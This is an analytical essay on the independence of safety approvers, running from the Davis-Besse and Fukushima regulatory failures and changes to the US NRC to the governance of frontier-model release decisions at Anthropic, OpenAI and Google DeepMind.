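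Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the reactor head so that control rods can move in and out of the fuel. Some of the nozzles at Davis-Besse cracked, and water leaked onto the surrounding steel. The heat boiled the water away, leaving increasingly concentrated acid. When FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, finally inspected the head in early 2002, it found that acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel, according to NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power. Only the lining, about a centimetre thick, still held back water at roughly 150 times normal air pressure. If it had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water and depended on its emergency systems.

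GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island.

### What the inspectors had seen

The leak left many signs. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told Ideastream Public Media (2002) that by 1998 acid crystals covered the outside of the vessel so thickly that workers couldn't see the metal. He said FirstEnergy had failed to report early signs of corrosion to the NRC. In 1999 workers had to clean the building's air coolers nine times, after several years without needing to clean them. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the deposits were reddish-brown, but that FirstEnergy thought the coolers themselves were rusting. The company later admitted that it had noticed each problem but had not seen what they meant together.

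NRC inspectors had some of the same evidence. During a refuelling shutdown in 2000, a resident inspector saw a photograph, reproduced in GAO (2004), of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. GAO concluded that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaking tubes and corrosion but did not recognise their importance or fully pass the information on.

The inspector had the access that outsiders need most, and FirstEnergy could not dismiss her or cut her pay. Neither her access nor her job security could help if she didn't know what the rust meant. A specialist at headquarters might have known, but only if someone had shown him the photograph.

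The NRC had also given its inspectors little reason for alarm. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC agreed in 1993 that leaking nozzles were unlikely to cause extensive corrosion of a reactor head, because somebody would detect a leak before it did much damage. That conclusion depended on people treating a leak as urgent, which they were less likely to do once experts had called serious damage unlikely.

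The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, later investigated how the agency had handled the 2000 shutdown. Bell reported in *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry* (2004) that the NRC acknowledged "an institutional failure". This seems fairer than blaming the inspector who saw the photograph, since the agency was responsible for her training and for what its managers asked her.

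### Why the NRC let the plant keep running

The NRC did not know about the cavity, but it was worried about the cracks because a nozzle that cracked all the way around could break off and leave a hole in the vessel. On 3 August 2001 the agency asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. FirstEnergy wanted to keep Davis-Besse running until the end of March 2002, when it planned to refuel.

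NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. Eight days later, the director of the NRC's reactor office accepted a compromise that let FirstEnergy run the plant until 16 February if it took extra precautions. The NRC never issued the order.

Bell published a critical report on this decision on 30 December 2002. He found that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. He thought the delay fitted the agency's goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on plant owners but conflicted with the purpose of the inspections. He also found that the agency seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant, when it should act if it lacks reasonable assurance of safety. The director told Bell that he had never intended to issue the order because he lacked a legal basis for it, but the other responsible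 officials, including the agency's lawyers, had agreed to the draft.

NRC chairman Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, replied for a unanimous commission that four of the five findings were "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He had several good arguments. The staff's experts had all agreed that the cracks did not make it unsafe to keep the plant running until February, and Bell had not challenged their analysis. The August request had always allowed owners to justify a later date. The cracks FirstEnergy eventually found were of the size and type the staff had predicted. Meserve said the order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to justify a later date, and he called it hindsight to judge the decision by damage that nobody at the NRC had known about.

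He accepted part of the fifth finding, agreeing that the staff should have recorded their reasons earlier and made sure they understood FirstEnergy's precautions, which included an extra operator in the control room. In December 2002, a year after the decision, the NRC sent FirstEnergy a letter documenting its reasons.

Meserve's answer is persuasive about the cracks but less so about the delay. The NRC had postponed the inspection that would show whether its assumptions about the reactor head were correct, and had relied on information from the company that wanted the delay. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary paid $28 million to avoid prosecution and accepted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC while arguing for more time.

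GAO also criticized the analysis more harshly than Meserve did. It found that the NRC had no specific guidance for deciding when to shut down a plant, had borrowed guidance meant for licence changes, and had not always followed it. GAO considered the agency's risk estimate too low, yet even that estimate exceeded the level the NRC normally accepted. The NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft lacked balance.

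Nobody is certain how much difference the extra seven weeks made. FirstEnergy first concluded that the cavity had grown over several years. In 2007 resident inspectors learned of a new analysis that FirstEnergy had commissioned for a dispute with its insurer. According to the NRC, the analysts thought the cavity could have formed in as little as a few weeks. If they were right, a shutdown in December might have prevented much of the damage. But FirstEnergy had a financial interest in a finding of rapid growth, and the deposits of 1998 and 1999 suggest that the leak was much older.

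### Production at the plant and morale at the agency

FirstEnergy had strong reasons to wait for the refuelling shutdown. Stopping the reactor early would have meant losing electricity sales, and inspecting it during refuelling would have avoided an extra stop. The company's own investigation in 2002 concluded that managers had focused on production and done the minimum needed to satisfy the rules. Public Citizen, which was campaigning against the plant, argued in *NRC Should Revoke FirstEnergy's License for Davis-Besse Reactor* that the company resisted an early shutdown for financial reasons.

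The delay was a bad financial decision even for FirstEnergy. The plant stayed closed for two years, and the lost production cost far more than a new head, which a company spokesman had priced at about $4 million, or $15 million to $20 million with installation.

Public Citizen also cites a 2002 survey in which only 53 per cent of NRC employees thought it safe to speak up inside the agency. Protecting inspectors from the plant's operator does little good if they are afraid to raise concerns with their own managers.

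An NRC task force on the lessons of Davis-Besse concluded that the damage had been preventable. The agency and the industry had not followed up on experience from other plants, and the NRC had not connected what it already knew about this one. The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The recommendations mostly concerned what inspectors should look for and how the agency should share information. Better information would have helped with the photograph in 2000, but it is less clear that it would have changed the decision in November 2001, when senior officials already had a draft order in front of them.

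### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often win control over their regulators because each company gains a lot from lenient rules, while each member of the public loses only a little. Regulators may also depend on companies for technical knowledge or later jobs, or come to see problems as the companies do. Japan is a much clearer example of capture than Davis-Besse, which is at most a doubtful example because the NRC's experts appear to have believed their own analysis.

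Until 2012, Japan's main nuclear regulator was the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between NISA and other parts of the ministry, so an inspector who delayed a reactor might later work for the people whose plans she had upset.

Japan's regulators had given little protection to people who reported problems. In 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had inspected the Fukushima Daiichi plant for General Electric, told them that its owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had hidden cracks in a reactor. The regulators revealed his identity to TEPCO and had the company investigate itself. In *Trump has undermined the agency* (Nilsen, 2026), Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, says that such "self-inspections" had overlooked safety problems at the plant.

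On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant's outside power supply, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its backup generators. Without power to cool them, three reactors melted down.

In July 2012, an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. The commission found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA knew that TEPCO had not dealt with the danger, but never ordered it to. NISA had also failed to pass on to Japanese operators the precautions against a total loss of power that the NRC introduced after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

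The commission described this as regulatory capture. TEPCO and the other power companies knew more about their plants than the regulators did, and they used that advantage to delay or weaken new rules. The regulators also had a reason not to demand improvements. Doing so would have meant admitting that the plants they had already approved were not safe enough, which could help people suing to close those plants.

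### The inspectors at Fukushima Daiichi

NISA kept inspectors at Fukushima Daiichi, as the NRC does at American plants, and several were there when the earthquake struck. According to a separate investigation committee set up by the Japanese government, they had all left by the next morning for an emergency centre about five kilometres away.

The minister in charge of NISA wanted inspectors back at the plant, and four returned on 13 March. They stayed mainly in the emergency building, where they collected TEPCO's figures and reported them by telephone. They left again on 14 March, after an explosion at the third reactor, while TEPCO's workers kept trying to cool the fuel.

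Although the inspectors were in danger and operating the reactors was TEPCO's job, the government badly needed an account of events that did not come from TEPCO. Inspectors who only repeated the company's figures could not tell Prime Minister Naoto Kan whether those figures were right. Kan was so dissatisfied with the information he was getting that he flew to the plant on 12 March.

The inspectors left partly because NISA had not prepared them for an accident this severe. NISA considered such an accident practically impossible, which is probably why it had not taught them what to do in one.

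### A separate regulator and a one-way transfer rule

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The new agency is attached to the environment ministry, which does not promote nuclear power. The prime minister appoints the five commissioners who run it, with the Diet's consent, and the law limits the grounds for dismissing them.

The law also created a "no-return rule" that bars officials who join the authority from transferring back to government offices that promote nuclear power. It allowed exceptions during the first five years, when the authority had to build up its workforce. Officials bound by the rule no longer have to consider how a future employer in the industry ministry will view their decisions.

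The rule does not remove every old connection. Most of the authority's first staff came from NISA, and new officials can still arrive from the industry ministry. The rule also gives staff fewer jobs to move to if their careers stall, which could make recruitment harder.

In November 2024 the authority rejected an application to restart a reactor at the Tsuruga plant because it could not rule out an active fault underneath. This was its first refusal of a restart under the rules it wrote after Fukushima.

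### Trump's order to reform the NRC

The United States separated nuclear regulation from promotion much earlier than Japan. The Atomic Energy Commission did both until Congress split it up in 1974. The Department of Energy now promotes nuclear power, while the NRC licenses and inspects plants. Congress gave the NRC five commissioners and allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

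On 23 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, arguing that the NRC had become too cautious. According to *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the government approved the construction of 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two approved since then have entered commercial operation. Trump argued that the NRC had tried to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. He added that people without nuclear power use other energy sources, which also carry risks, including pollution.

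This last argument is serious, since a regulator that is blamed for accidents but not for unbuilt plants has a reason to be too strict. The drop in new reactors is weaker evidence, because other costs of building a plant could also have caused it.

Trump told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. He ordered it to reorganise, cut its staff and rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The new rules must give the NRC at most 18 months to decide whether to license a new reactor and one year to decide whether to extend the life of an old one. They must also reduce "unnecessary burdens" in the inspection programme, which is much the same aim that Bell had criticised at Davis-Besse.

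The order enforces the deadlines by requiring the new rules to cap the hourly fees that the NRC collects from applicants. If a reviewer still has an unanswered safety question when the fees reach the cap, the NRC has to pay for any further work from other funds. This partly protects applicants from slow reviews, but it also gives the agency a reason to stop asking questions.

The White House has also gained more influence over reactor safety rules. Nilsen reports that its Office of Management and Budget can now review and approve them, which it did not do before. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists told her that Trump's orders had "essentially broken the independence of the NRC".

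### The removal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025, three weeks after signing the order, Trump fired Commissioner Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. Trump had appointed Hanson in 2020, and President Biden made him chair in 2021. The Senate approved his renomination in 2024 by a large bipartisan majority, according to E&E News' *Trump firing of NRC commissioner jars agency's leadership*. No president had fired an NRC commissioner before, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*.

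The e-mail dismissing Hanson gave no reason, and he said that Trump had fired him without cause. NPR's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman, Anna Kelly, as saying that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction". She added that the president could remove employees within his own executive branch.

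HBOS and Paul Moore disagreed about why he had lost his job, whereas the White House openly said it removed Hanson for a lack of alignment. It did not identify a safety decision that he had got wrong, and no evidence has emerged that a particular decision led to his removal. But the other commissioners now knew that a president could remove them for disagreeing with him.

Congressman Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, objected that Congress had deliberately made the NRC independent, according to House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Pallone Blasts Trump for Illegally Firing NRC Commissioner* (2025). The Breakthrough Institute (2025), which favours building more reactors, also criticised the commissioner's removal, saying it raised serious questions about the administration's strategy. The NRC said it had worked with fewer than five commissioners before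 and could do so again.

### Trump v. Slaughter

The legal question reached the Supreme Court through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. Trump had fired Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic commissioner in March 2025. The law protected FTC commissioners in the same way as NRC commissioners, and the Supreme Court had upheld the FTC protection in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*.

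On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court overruled that decision 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the majority that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone. He reasoned that officials who use that power on the president's behalf must answer to him, and that he must be able to remove them, so that voters can hold him responsible for what they do. The majority also doubted that independent agencies were ever truly independent, because officials free from the president often become more dependent on Congress.

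The case concerned only the FTC. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* describes similar protections at other agencies as being on "precarious legal footing". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who dissented, listed the NRC among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt, according to the National Law Review.

Jud Mathews, a law professor at Penn State, goes further in *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), arguing that the NRC is no longer independent. He is probably right. The majority left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, but the NRC issues binding rules, grants licences and fines companies. The Court treated the Federal Reserve as a special case because it resembles the early national banks, which the NRC does not.

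Supporters of the ruling say it makes regulation more accountable to voters, while critics fear it will politicise decisions on nuclear energy and product safety (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A president could use this control to counter regulatory capture by dismissing a commissioner who had grown too close to the industry. But the current president wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050 and has mostly told the NRC to move faster.

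His position now resembles that of Japan's industry minister before 2012, who was responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. But the NRC is still a separate agency with its own legal duties, and its staff don't rotate through the department that promotes reactors. It is too early to say whether the change has made any plant less safe.

### What remains behind the inspectors

The ruling concerned the heads of an agency, not its ordinary staff. A resident inspector therefore keeps her civil service protection and her access to the plant, and she can still rely on the terms of its licence. Her position is weaker when those terms are unclear and someone has to decide whether to order a shutdown, as at Davis-Besse.

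Courts can help with some of these decisions. Mathews points out in The Regulatory Review that the law still requires the NRC to ensure adequate protection of public health and safety, and judges can overturn a licence that doesn't meet this standard. However, judges would usually rule after the decision, and they know less about reactors than the agency does. American courts also seldom review a regulator's decision not to enforce a rule, so they could have done little about the delay in 2001. Mathews hopes that insurers will raise premiums for careless operators and that Congress will watch the agency more closely.

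The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the agency remains an independent regulator but that "independence does not mean isolation", according to Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). He defined success as "shovels in the ground", meaning the start of construction. He also promised senators that there would be "no rubber-stamping", according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. Even if he is sincere, a chairman who measures success by construction, and whom the president can replace, has less reason to support an inspector whose finding would delay it.

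In February 2026 the NRC announced that it would put licensing and inspection teams under the same managers. POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reports that the agency wants a single point of accountability and better coordination from the start of each project. The change may let inspectors learn about new designs earlier. But a manager who must meet an 18-month licensing deadline may also supervise inspectors whose findings could make her miss it.

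The NRC is also losing experienced people. GAO's *Nuclear Power* found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators that many of those who left were senior specialists. Their loss matters because, as Davis-Besse showed, an inspector who sees something strange needs a specialist who can explain it.

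Nilsen also reported that the NRC proposed its largest inspection cut, 56 per cent, for emergency preparedness. Jeremy Groom, who was running the agency's reactor office, argued that these inspections yielded few findings because plant owners managed their programmes well. An NRC employee replied that inspectors had found significant problems that the plants had missed, but did not expect the cuts to cause another major accident.

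Two bodies that check the NRC's work may also become weaker. On 17 November 2026 the agency published a rule limiting its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts, mainly to the reviews the law requires. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the committee would no longer routinely review applications to extend reactors' lives, and would lose its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The committee's chairman supports the change, which takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. The White House has also proposed a 24.2 per cent budget cut for the NRC's inspector general, whose office investigated the Davis-Besse decision, compared with an 8.1 per cent cut for the agency as a whole.

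## Safety approvers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

AI developers mostly write the rules for their own safety approvers and can rewrite them, whereas a nuclear operator needs its regulator's approval before it weakens the independence of its quality staff. At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer decide together. At OpenAI, the chief executive decides, but a committee of directors can halt a release. Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff.

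### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic adopted the policy in September 2023 and issued five new versions between February and July 2026. The version that took effect on 8 July bases the main decisions on a document called a Risk Report (Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

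Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists assess the dangers of its models and write a Risk Report, in which they must explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risks. Other staff check the draft for weaknesses and comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer read the report and the comments, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the development or launch plans that depend on it can go ahead. They send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the directors.

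Anthropic's directors see the staff's criticisms even if the executives reject them, but usually only after the executives have decided. At HBOS, by contrast, Paul Moore had to circulate the full version of a critical report himself.

The officer's other duties include approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions. The policy doesn't specify which decisions are relevant, or what happens if the officer and the chief executive disagree. The wording suggests that both must agree, which would let the officer block a launch by withholding approval, but a chief executive who wanted to launch might interpret it differently.

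Her authority is still clearer than her independence. Anthropic promises to keep the post but describes its holder only as "a designated member of staff". The policy has no rule on who appoints her, whom she reports to or who can remove her. The board must approve any change to the policy, in consultation with the Trust, so the executives cannot abolish the post by themselves, but they may be able to give it to someone else. Under the Basel guidelines for banks, the board or its risk committee would also have to approve a replacement.

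Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024, according to AI Productivity. Both men co-founded Anthropic. Kaplan was also its chief science officer, and Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) describes him as guiding long-term research and helping oversee the development of new models. If he still holds the post, he approves models that he helped create.

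The Basel guidelines discourage this kind of double role, but a research chief learns about a troubling test result early and understands what it means. Credit Suisse's credit risk staff, by contrast, had to ask the business for basic information about Archegos. The drawback is that a research chief also knows how much work went into the model and has colleagues waiting for it, which could make him reluctant to delay it.

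Kaplan would be hard to force out. He is one of seven founders who together control most of the votes on general shareholder matters, and his departure over a safety dispute would cause a scandal. An employee who succeeded him would not have that protection. Kaplan's large shareholding also gives him a financial interest in the launches he approves.

### When an Anthropic officer can refuse

An officer could justify a refusal more easily under the first versions of the policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, those versions linked specific capabilities to the protections a model would need, and Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put those protections in place in time. The officer could cite the capability threshold, much as a resident inspector can cite the reactor's licence when a cooling pump fails.

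Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic now promises to delay only under certain competitive conditions. If it has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Anthropic says it may also pause in other circumstances, but an officer who wants such a pause has to persuade the chief executive on the merits.

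The old thresholds were less firm than they looked, because somebody had to judge whether a model had crossed one. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted in the same announcement that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Even so, an officer who could point to an agreed limit had a stronger position than one who has to argue that the risks outweigh the benefits.

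The board and the Trust, as well as the executives, must approve the Risk Report if an argument about marginal risk plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to launch a model. For example, Anthropic might find that a new model could help a small group make a biological weapon, but argue that launching it would add little to the danger because three competitors already sell models that would help just as much.

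A second check is sensible here because almost any company in a race can make the same argument. However, the policy doesn't specify who decides whether the argument played a major role. In practice, the chief executive and the officer probably decide, since they handle the report first. They could avoid the extra approval by concluding that the model was acceptable without the comparison.

### Reporting violations at Anthropic

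Anthropic's staff can report possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously or under their own names. Reports can go to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including unsubstantiated ones, and the company must tell it promptly about any substantiated violation that poses a material safety risk.

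Anthropic also promises to protect people who make these reports from retaliation. It says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public, as HBOS tried to do in its settlement with Moore. In February 2026 it expanded the reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations, and in March it published the updated procedures.

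These rules should help the officer hear bad news from engineers, but they do less to protect the officer herself. If she refuses to approve a launch, she is exercising her judgment, not necessarily reporting a violation, so it is unclear whether the ban on retaliation covers her. Anthropic would also be investigating its own conduct, whereas an employee at a nuclear plant can take a similar complaint to the Department of Labor.

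### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose many of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of the newest is Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January.

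The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect and remove directors. By late 2023, they had chosen one director out of five. They can now choose a majority, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, which examined the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing in 2026.

The trustees still have no direct way to protect an officer. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* likewise found nothing in the prospectus that gave the Trust direct power over the chief executive. If the chief executive dismissed an officer for refusing to approve a launch, the trustees could press the directors to intervene and replace any who refused. That would be a drastic response to one dismissal, and the launch might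 well be over before the trustees finished.

The trustees gained some more practical powers in April 2026. They can now demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers and must brief them regularly. An officer who expected the chief executive to overrule her could suggest that the trustees ask for a review, which would at least bring her concerns to someone who doesn't work for him.

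Critics doubt that the Trust would survive a serious conflict with Anthropic's shareholders. Its designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent. They called this "a kind of failsafe" for investors and said the required majority would grow over time. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the trustees might therefore have little real power. Fortune (2026) called the investors' power a "kill switch", although the academic paper it was reporting on still considered Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

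Anthropic has since completed its listing, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*, and the new share structure gives the founders more voting power. Through a jointly owned company, they hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot form a majority without them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If he is right, the people best placed to override the trustees include Kaplan and the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

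The founders are also influential on the board. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, chairs it and, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, sits on the nominations and governance committee. An officer with a complaint about the chief executive would therefore be taking it to a board chaired by his sister.

The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The Responsible Scaling Officer would be a natural fit to report to this committee, but the July policy doesn't mention it. Narasimhan comes from an industry where companies must satisfy a regulator before selling a product. Both men would still need the officer, or someone like her, to explain the technical evidence.

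### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A reporting line to the board helps an officer only if the directors can stand up to the chief executive. OpenAI's directors tried to in November 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had lost their confidence. They had no duty to increase profits for shareholders and could dismiss him without asking investors.

TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes the campaign to reinstate Altman. Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, pressed for his return, as did venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable shares in the company. Most of the staff threatened to leave. Five days later Altman was chief executive again, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned.

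The directors had the formal authority they needed, but they could not use it and keep a functioning company. A board may therefore be unable to protect a safety approver who relies on it. If she blocked a launch and the chief executive threatened to resign over it, the directors would face pressure from the same investors and employees.

The episode is better evidence about the dismissal of a popular chief executive than about ordinary disagreements over safety, because the directors were not defending a safety officer and gave the public little explanation of what Altman had done wrong. Employees would find it much easier to accept a delay to one launch, for a reason the board could publish, than the loss of their chief executive, and some might even support the delay.

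Alarmed investors and customers asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, its general counsel, told them it could not, but Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that it could. Israel's answer reassured the investors and customers, but if the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive, it has less power to back a safety officer against him.

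### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI divides the work between employees and directors. Employees on the Safety Advisory Group review evidence about dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, and the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision. Members of the group can therefore advise against a launch but cannot block it, and they work for the chief executive they advise.

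The directors' role has become stronger since 2023. In May 2024, soon after two leaders of OpenAI's safety work resigned, the board formed the Safety and Security Committee. One of them, Jan Leike, had complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At first the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, and OpenAI (2024) listed Altman among the directors leading it, so he would have been helping to judge his own decisions. Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* that he left the committee that September. OpenAI also gave the committee the power to delay a launch and made Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, its chair.

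OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after reviews by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its business became a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit, and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

The committee can halt a release, which is more than most bank risk officers can do. Its members are directors, so the chief executive cannot dismiss them on his own, and they don't run the research or sell the products. But the power to halt a release is different from a rule that nothing can launch without the committee's consent. To intervene, the committee needs to know before the launch that something is wrong, and like Silicon Valley Bank's risk committee, it gets most of its information from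 the company.

Paul Christiano's appointment in September 2026 should make the committee harder to mislead, because a director with his background can ask which tests the company skipped as well as whether it passed the ones it ran. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later evaluated frontier models for the United States government. In 2023 he was also one of Anthropic's trustees.

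Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit. According to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, however, he has a seat on the Foundation's board and on the Safety and Security Committee, but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He can hear how the executives justify a launch, but any power he has to stop it comes through the committee, where other members can outvote him.

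According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026), Christiano publicly warned that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. After that warning, he would find it awkward to approve a launch with weak safeguards. His resignation would also embarrass OpenAI, which gives him some influence beyond his vote.

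The appointment limits Christiano's work for the government. The Foundation describes him as a current senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests frontier models. In that role, he will recuse himself from all matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. This should keep him from judging OpenAI or its competitors for the government, but it also deprives the centre of an experienced evaluator. Financial News' *OpenAI Recruits Former U.S. AI Safety Official as Director* (2026) reported criticism that AI companies were hiring senior officials to influence regulation. Japan's no-return rule for nuclear officials addresses a similar worry.

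Another weakness is that the committee is not fully separate from the company, because Bret Taylor chairs both the Foundation's board and the company's. The arrangement may not be permanent. One critic told Fortune that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement. OpenAI would need to persuade them, which is more than Anthropic has to do before it changes its policy.

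None of this protects the employees in the Safety Advisory Group from dismissal. The committee can stop a release on the group's advice only if those employees are willing to give it and it reaches the directors unaltered.

### Google DeepMind's review councils

Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, makes groups responsible for approval. Its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a plan, and an "appropriate" governance body reviews and approves it. The framework gave three examples: Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council.

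For some capabilities, the company also promised not to make a model generally available until one of these bodies had accepted the argument that it was safe. This resembles a hold point at a nuclear plant. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models.

Two of the three council leaders also have other senior jobs. In April 2025 Google DeepMind named Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist, as the leader of the AGI Safety Council. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King, who worked on responsibility full time. Legg and Ibrahim are senior enough to stop a launch, but they also share responsibility for the company's success, so their position is closer to Kaplan's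 than to a bank chief risk officer's.

A council gives its members some protection that a single officer lacks, because a chief executive would find it harder to punish eight people for a joint decision than one person for refusing to sign. But each member can more easily assume that someone else has checked the evidence, and a member with doubts may give way to the majority without leaving a record. The February 2025 framework did not specify who appoints or removes members, how a council settles disagreements, or which council has the final decision when more than one could be "appropriate".

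### Twelve frameworks compared

Other developers give even less detail about who can refuse approval. In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, compared the safety frameworks of twelve developers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores each company on 65 weighted criteria drawn from standards in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking, and gives supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

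Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34 per cent, and Cohere the lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. On governance, which includes decision-making, challenge, audit and board oversight, the median was 20 per cent. A company that adopted the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent. The gap between that score and the median was wider for governance than for any other part of the frameworks, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries without waiting for new research.

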